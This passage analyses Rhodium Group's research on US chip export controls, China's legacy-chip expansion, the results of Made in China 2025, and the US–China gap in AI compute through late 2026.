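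Rhodium disagreed with press reports that the rules were light. It thought they could do serious damage if Japan, the Netherlands and Germany adopted similar ones, above all by cutting off repairs and spare parts for machines already in China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* described them as a bombshell. The guests on *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, from the Chinese technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, were unimpressed and thought China's stockpiling might already have made the rules partly obsolete. Rhodium's own import data support this view, since the surge in imports of advanced equipment peaked in late 2023, a year before the rules.

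*Slaying Self-Reliance* also concluded that American controls had so far sped up China's campaign to make its own chips and tools. The combined sales of China's five largest listed toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters, a period that began at about the time of the first controls, which fits the claim. But China had set up its national chip fund in 2014, and its chipmakers were expanding anyway, so the figures don't show how much of the growth the controls caused.

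Foreign toolmakers' boom in China ended slowly, although Rhodium had expected it to end quickly if the allies cooperated. Between the second quarter of 2024 and early 2026, sales in China fell by about 3% a year for the leading foreign companies and grew by 36% a year for the top five Chinese companies, according to Goujon and colleagues. Foreign companies still held about three-quarters of the Chinese market.

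### *Thin Ice* and the case against older chips

Controls on advanced chips gave Chinese companies another reason to invest in legacy chips, which go into cars, medical devices, weapons and almost all other electronic products. In *Thin Ice*, Rhodium Group set out four arguments American officials were making about the danger of this investment, and the policies that might follow from each.

| Argument | Feared harm | Possible policies |
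|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | Subsidised Chinese factories sell below cost, and rivals stop investing | Anti-dumping duties; tariffs on chips or on goods that contain them |
| Import substitution | Chinese chips replace foreign ones in China and later elsewhere | Subsidies for Western chipmakers; limits on their investment in China; Entity List |
| Coercion | Beijing cuts off supplies in a crisis | Bans on government purchases; stockpiles; limits on the share bought from China |
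| Cybersecurity | Someone tampers with chips during design or production | Bans on Chinese components in cars, telecoms and other critical systems |

The first argument applies to some chips much more than others. A manufacturer can replace one simple power or analogue chip with another fairly easily. Replacing a microcontroller means rewriting software and redesigning the product around it, so a lower price may not be enough to justify switching.

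*Thin Ice* defined overcapacity as factories running well below about 80% of capacity and kept going by state investment. The evidence of this was inconclusive. The utilisation rates that SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip reported were moving towards the world average as the industry recovered from the swings of the pandemic.

Rhodium looked at investment and construction plans as well as utilisation, because utilisation gives little information about unfinished factories and a foundry can keep its lines busy by cutting prices. From 2015 to 2022, Chinese foundries spent far more on new plant relative to their sales than foreign competitors did. China accounted for 55% of planned new legacy capacity, or about 4 million wafers a month, compared with 3.3 million in the rest of the world. Chinese foundries were reportedly winning customers with lower prices, and foreign rivals had cut theirs by 10 to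 30% in response.

Rhodium acknowledged that high investment is weaker evidence than it looks. Young companies invest heavily before they have much to sell, and a chip factory takes years to build. The construction plans are stronger evidence, but only if companies carry them out and demand grows more slowly than capacity.

The figures for state support are also hard to reconcile. *Thin Ice* reports that the Chinese state put more than $150 billion into chips over the previous decade. A year earlier, *Running on Ice* gave around $150 billion as China's commitment for the whole period from 2014 to 2030, which implies much less spending so far.

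There is a good case that the danger was overstated. Chinese companies supplied only about 12% of the chips sold in China in 2023, so they had plenty of room to grow at home without flooding other markets. Demand from Chinese carmakers was rising quickly. Western carmakers had reason to oppose restrictions because they wanted cheap chips to compete with Chinese electric cars. The German and Dutch governments argued that more controls would only push China to replace foreign chips faster and deprive European companies of revenue. *Thin Ice* itself said that fears of a glut might prove exaggerated if Chinese demand held up. But if China's economy is as weak as Rosen believes, more of the new output will have to go abroad.

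Rhodium called export controls the "messier option" for older chips. Many machines can make both older and advanced chips, so wider controls would be hard to define and enforce, and allies were already reluctant to accept the existing ones. Export controls also restrict trade in the wrong direction for three of the four arguments, because they limit what Chinese factories can buy, while an American company may still buy chips from a Chinese company on the Entity List.

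The United States already charged a 25% tariff on chips from China, but most Chinese chips arrive inside finished electronics and avoid it. To change what companies buy, Washington would have to tax the products that contain the chips, which would raise prices for consumers and require companies to trace thousands of small parts.

### The trade investigation and China's growing share

*Thin Ice* judged trade sanctions on national security grounds the most likely response. One route was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative open a case without an industry complaint. In December 2024 the office opened one on legacy chips and the substrates used for some power chips, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2024) reported. A year later it found China's practices unreasonable and harmful to American commerce, but it set the additional tariff at zero, with an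 increase to follow in June 2027.

Rhodium correctly identified the legal tool seven months in advance. The tariff's postponement also fits its warning that any restriction would have to give buyers time to find other suppliers. Until a higher rate takes effect, the case offers no evidence on whether tariffs can move orders away from Chinese factories.

Chinese capacity has grown faster than expected. *Thin Ice* put China's share of legacy chip production at about 31% at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015, and quoted a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that China would have 39% of capacity by 2027. Goujon and colleagues put China's share at 40% in 2025 and expect it to reach about half by the end of the decade.

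TrendForce made the forecast and Rhodium produced the later figure, so the two may not measure quite the same thing. Rhodium's newer series also gives 32% for 2023 instead of 31%. This one-point difference does not change the trend, but it makes "two years early" approximate. The Federal Reserve (2025) put China's legacy share at 30.2%, using data up to the third quarter of 2023. This is a useful check but not a fully independent one, because it relies on factory records from the industry association SEMI, which Rhodium also uses in its capacity charts.

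The growth in capacity has confirmed the least disputed part of *Thin Ice*, but a larger share does not prove the harm that officials feared. In 2026, Goujon and colleagues still described falling prices and lost markets outside China as possibilities. The effect of the growth on other countries' chipmakers is still disputed.

### Did Made in China 2025 work?

China's chip factories are part of a wider industrial programme, Made in China 2025. Beijing announced it in 2015, aiming to make the country a leader in ten industries and less dependent on foreign technology. In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) assessed the results for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with the companies that the programme supports.

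Rhodium Group judged success by whether China imported less and whether Chinese companies replaced foreign ones at home, could compete abroad and led in technology. For most industries, it chose at least two or three products in each branch and combined trade figures, market shares and patents with interviews and a survey of Chamber members. It measured dependence on imports by the share of product categories in which China imported at least twice as much as it exported. From 2015 to 2023, that share fell from 30% to 22% in advanced electronics, but only from 41% to 40% in aerospace.

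State support grew over the decade, though not always where the plan directed it. Average government grants to listed companies rose by 80% between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than the economy. Companies outside the ten industries gained at least as much as those inside. Tax breaks for innovation grew much faster, by almost 29% a year from 2018 to 2022. Investment through state-backed funds increased more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Cheap loans from state banks probably mattered even more, but are harder to measure.

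Much of the reduction in imports came from foreign companies moving production to China, often under pressure. South Korean companies, for example, own about 62% of China's memory chip production. China therefore did better at making products at home than at replacing foreign producers. The table compares some of the targets with Rhodium Group's findings.

| Industry | Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
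| Farm machinery | 95% made in China | About 90% in 2023 |
| Industrial robots | Chinese companies hold 70% of the home market | 17 to 34% in 2021, depending on type; reportedly ahead of foreign companies by 2024 |
| High-end machine tools | Chinese companies hold 80% of the home market | About 15% |
| Large passenger aircraft | Chinese companies hold 10% of the home market | 16 C919 airliners built |
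| Chips | No explicit target | Chinese companies met 10 to 15% of memory demand in 2022; SMIC reached 7 nanometres |

The greatest successes were in electric cars, where Chinese companies had 58% of the world market by early 2024, and in ships, solar power and telecoms equipment. Chinese companies did best where the home market was very large, the industry needed a lot of capital, or no foreign company had yet established a lead. Advanced chips offered few of these advantages and remained one of the country's main weaknesses, despite heavy support. The study also corrects two earlier Rhodium notes that treated 70% self-sufficiency in chips as an official goal of the plan. The 70% target was for core components and key materials in general.

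The study gives a good account of what changed after 2015 but cannot show how much of that change the programme caused. China was already nearly self-sufficient in power equipment and high-speed rail by then, and a growing market would have attracted foreign factories anyway.

It also found that local governments had wasted money on duplicate projects and were struggling to pay for them. Productivity growth had stalled, and support for producers over households had left industries such as cars, batteries and legacy chips with more capacity than Chinese buyers needed. Companies exported the surplus, which worsened China's trade disputes. Rosen and his co-authors concluded that China's industries could grow stronger even as its economy slowed.

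The European Chamber of Commerce in China was less positive in 2025. It found that China had missed several key targets and had a clear technological lead in only three of the ten industries: shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars (NBC Connecticut reported the findings). The US Chamber judged the plan more successful. The opening pages of the next report it commissioned from Rhodium Group state that results had matched the plan's ambitions "to a striking degree". That is true of electric cars and ships, but not of aircraft and machine tools, where China missed its targets, or of advanced chips, where it still depends on foreign technology.

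## AI policy and the gap in computing power, 2025 to December 2026

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended its controls on advanced AI chips to the whole world. Eighteen close partners could keep buying the chips freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. Other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if they adopted American chip controls. American cloud companies could build beyond these caps if they kept at least half of their compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one capped country.

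A week later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier, and cost about 4% as much to use. DeepSeek also made R1 open-weight, publishing its learned parameters so that anyone could run or adapt it.

### Five assumptions behind US policy

In *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon and colleagues argued that large amounts of compute were still necessary after R1, because developers with more chips could copy DeepSeek's methods and build bigger models. But they expected cheap open models to spread worldwide, which cast doubt on several assumptions behind US policy. The table compares the weak points Rhodium identified in February 2025 with its position in August 2026, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

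| Assumption | Weak point in February 2025 | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls will hold back China's chipmaking | Japanese and Dutch companies could still service machines in Chinese factories | China still makes 7-nanometre chips; Congress is considering a bill to stop the servicing |
| Chinese AI will stay in China | Foreign developers were adopting DeepSeek's models | True of chips and cloud services, but not of models |
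| Other countries will depend on American AI and accept conditions | The caps limited American companies' own growth, and governments would resent rationing | Washington has dropped the caps and bargains with each country |
| American developers can protect their investment in the best models | Followers could match a new model within months and charge far less | American models lead, but companies send routine work to cheaper Chinese ones |
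| AI will need a huge increase in electricity | Efficient models and scattered data centres could slow or move the demand | Power limits construction in the US and allied countries |

Rhodium expected the Trump administration to simplify the framework and bargain with countries over access to chips. Instead, the Commerce Department announced the framework's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before the rules were due to take effect. Washington did go on to bargain, and has made some trade deals, including one with Malaysia, conditional on support for its export controls.

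*Silent Saboteurs* also predicted that the ban on sales to China would soon cover weaker chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. New restrictions that spring covered the H20, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. The administration then reversed course and let Nvidia and AMD resume sales in August in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). In December it approved the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. On 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Rhodium had foreseen chip deals with countries like the United Arab Emirates, but not with China.

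Its judgement about open models has held up best. Chinese developers accounted for 41% of model downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 31%. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Neither site covers the whole market. Hugging Face's figures exclude closed models, and OpenRouter attracts users who want to compare models and prices.

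### Scoring eight layers of technology

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that Washington pays too much attention to chips, cloud services and models, where the United States is strong. The study adds five layers to these three and scores China against the G7+ on a scale from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). The G7+ is the study's term for the G7, all EU countries, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

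For most products, the score is the share of world production multiplied by four. The G7+ countries make 83% of etching machines, for a score of 3.3, and all lithography machines at the level counted, for a score of 4.0. Rhodium averages product scores into group scores, and group scores into layer scores. The G7+ score of 3.2 for semiconductors is the average of equipment (3.5), materials (3.7), older chips (2.0), leading-edge chips (3.6) and memory (3.1). For a few layers, Rhodium also uses the size of the home market or a measure of technical ability.

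| Layer | US | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In semiconductors, the United States alone scores barely higher than China. Most of the G7+ lead comes from US partners, so the pooled score reflects what the bloc could withhold from China if all its members agreed. They often disagree, as in the dispute over machine servicing. Rhodium acknowledges that the G7+ is not united and says its members still have to build a working coalition.

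Averages also hide bottlenecks, because a factory that lacks one essential machine cannot make up for it with others. China scores 0.8 in memory, mostly because of its ordinary memory chips, but SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85% of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron holds the rest. The G7+ has similar weaknesses. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cable that data centres need in large amounts.

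China and the G7+ both score 2.7 for AI models. Rhodium bases this score on downloads of open-weight models and on an index of capability from the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 tests. On that index, American developers have made every model that advanced the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have followed three to fourteen months behind. Rhodium does not publish separate scores for capability and downloads. If it converted downloads to points in the usual way, China's 41% share would be worth 1.6 points, and a combined score of 2.7 would require about 3.8 out of 4 for capability. In that case, a lag of several months would lower China's score very little, while the best American models get no points for downloads because their owners don't release the weights.

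The tie fairly describes competition between good, cheap models, but it is weak evidence of who can build the strongest one. It also doesn't measure use. Among the 20 most visited AI websites in June 2026, Western sites had more than 15 billion visits and Chinese sites had about 1 billion.

The study ends with two scenarios for 2035, "Winning" and "Game Over", whose scores depend on Rhodium's assumptions. In "Game Over", for example, Rhodium assumes that China's share of capacity at 7 nanometres and below rises to 25%, from 7% now. In "Winning", the allies stop trying to freeze Chinese chipmaking at a particular node and instead protect their lead in total available compute.

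### How much compute could China build?

Electricity will probably not limit China's computing power. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than twice what the United States could. The estimate counts electricity that would be available at $80 per megawatt-hour or less after other demand has grown. Much of it would come from existing coal plants, most of which run well under half the time.

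However, Chinese data centres will mostly have to use Chinese chips. Huawei's largest AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing, so the 280 gigawatts in China would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia's system. Rhodium thinks that would still be enough to match total American compute.

The calculation assumes that the efficiency gap stays the same until 2030. If it doubled, the figure would fall to 56 gigawatts, and Rhodium's conclusion would be much less secure. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Nvidia's best chips had five to eight times the computing power of Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Those figures don't measure energy use, but they suggest that American hardware is improving faster.

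Chip production is a tighter limit. Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 China could make enough processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for 1.2 million to more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The number depends on the yield (the share of dies that work) and on how much of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI chips instead of phone processors.

The low estimate assumes that AI chips get 25% of that capacity, and the high one assumes 50% with a yield of 50%. The high estimate is five times the low one. Doubling the share of capacity accounts for a factor of two, so yield must account for the remaining factor of 2.5, which implies a yield of about 20% in the low estimate. *Silent Saboteurs* cited a press report that SMIC had already raised its Ascend yield from 20% to 40%. The table uses the same arithmetic for the cases between the two estimates.

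| Yield | 25% of capacity for AI chips | 50% of capacity for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 40% | 2.4 million | 4.8 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |

If SMIC has kept the yield it reportedly reached by early 2025, it would make about 2.4 million AI chips even at the lowest figure for AI's share of its capacity. Beijing could double that number by giving half of the capacity to AI chips, which would leave less for Huawei's phones.

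In the best case, the number of Ascends in 2027 would be close to the 6 million Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but each Ascend provides much less compute. If Feith's 17-fold gap is right, 6 million Ascends would provide as much compute as about 350,000 of Nvidia's best 2027 chips.

Actual output could fall below even the low estimate, which counts only processor dies and not the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. Huawei has a limited stockpile of this memory from before the December 2024 ban. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, aims to mass-produce a suitable type in 2026 but has not yet shown that it can. If it fails, China could be short of AI chips even if its factories make millions of good dies.

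### The remote access rule

Export controls restricted the shipment of chips to China, but Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips in data centres abroad. *Silent Saboteurs* predicted that Washington would turn its attention to this kind of remote access, which it did in November 2026.

According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, BIS issued the rule days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule was out by 18 November, when Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, discussed its consequences for CSIS. It has three main parts:

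- It restricts Chinese AI developers' use of American compute in overseas data centres.
- It adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, with a high risk that chips will be diverted to China.
- It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries.

Rhodium Group considers this the most important technology control of Trump's second term. The same administration had already approved the H200, and the two policies conflict.

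### The case for and against tighter controls

Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium thinks AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but may be getting close. Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls believe the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in compute. They add that if the technology is dangerous enough for American developers to slow down, those developers can risk doing so only if controls slow China too.

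After R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". Feith argues that "frontier AI increasingly rewards scale", because a developer with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. They say that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. ITIF also argues that "U.S. markets alone are simply not large enough" to pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The Lawfare article calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force.

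Other critics want to improve the controls or combine them with other policies. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, call the present system "the worst of both worlds" because technology still reaches China while American companies have less reason to invest. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, thinks controls can delay China but not secure a lasting American lead, and would combine narrower restrictions with sustained domestic investment.

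*Silent Saboteurs* pointed out that the companies in both camps have money at stake. Developers of closed models benefit if cheaper Chinese rivals cannot get chips, and Nvidia benefits from selling the chips.

The narrowing gap is weaker evidence against controls than it seems. Chinese developers say compute is their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions by a lack of compute. Chinese companies also caught up partly by renting American chips and by distilling stronger American models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. Rhodium thinks nobody can yet tell how much of their progress depended on these methods.

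The new rule should make that easier to judge. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be well within the range since 2023, so it would not by itself show that the controls had changed much.

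### Two policies, four results

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how each camp's policy would affect the American lead in compute. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever the machines are. The Chinese total includes rented, imported and smuggled chips as well as those made in China. The American total excludes American companies' data centres abroad, so the ratio probably understates their lead.

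Under a deal with China, Chinese companies would rent American compute through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would block remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives Rhodium's ratios, with Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute in brackets.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
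|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

Without strict enforcement, the United States would have six times as much compute as China in 2027. Doubling that ratio to twelve would mean halving the compute available to Chinese companies, assuming the American total stayed the same. By Rhodium's estimates, then, about half of China's compute in 2027 would come from sources that Washington could cut off. Data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) give a separate indication of the scale, showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

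The US lead in 2027 is slightly larger with a deal (seven times) than without one (six times), presumably because Rhodium assumes that even a deal would begin by ending smuggling and unregulated rental. The six-fold lead is close to the five-fold lead in an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which put the US share of the world's AI compute at 75% in April 2025 and China's at 15%.

Rhodium finds that by 2030 Chinese chip production matters most under strict enforcement, because Chinese companies would have few other sources of chips. Fast growth in Chinese output would reduce the American lead in compute from 17 times to 5 times under strict enforcement, and from 5 times to 3 times under a deal. In both cases, the growth adds Chinese compute worth about 13 or 14% of the American total. Choosing a deal over strict enforcement adds about the same amount, whether Chinese output grows slowly or fast.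 American policy therefore affects China's compute about as much as growth in Chinese chip output does, although these figures are approximate because the published ratios are rounded.

The ratios also allow a rough test of Huang's argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If he is entirely right, strict enforcement would lead to fast growth in Chinese output and a deal to slow growth, and the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal if recursive self-improvement arrives by then and much less if progress is gradual. The ratios don't measure the revenue a deal would bring in or the leverage it might give Washington over Beijing.

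Rhodium Group doubts that Trump will commit to either course. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House to produce a muddled policy between the two, while Beijing continues to replace American technology. Congress could still push the policy towards enforcement. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the MATCH Act, which would make allies stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories. If it passed and the allies complied, those machines would gradually wear out, and fast growth in Chinese chip output would become less likely.
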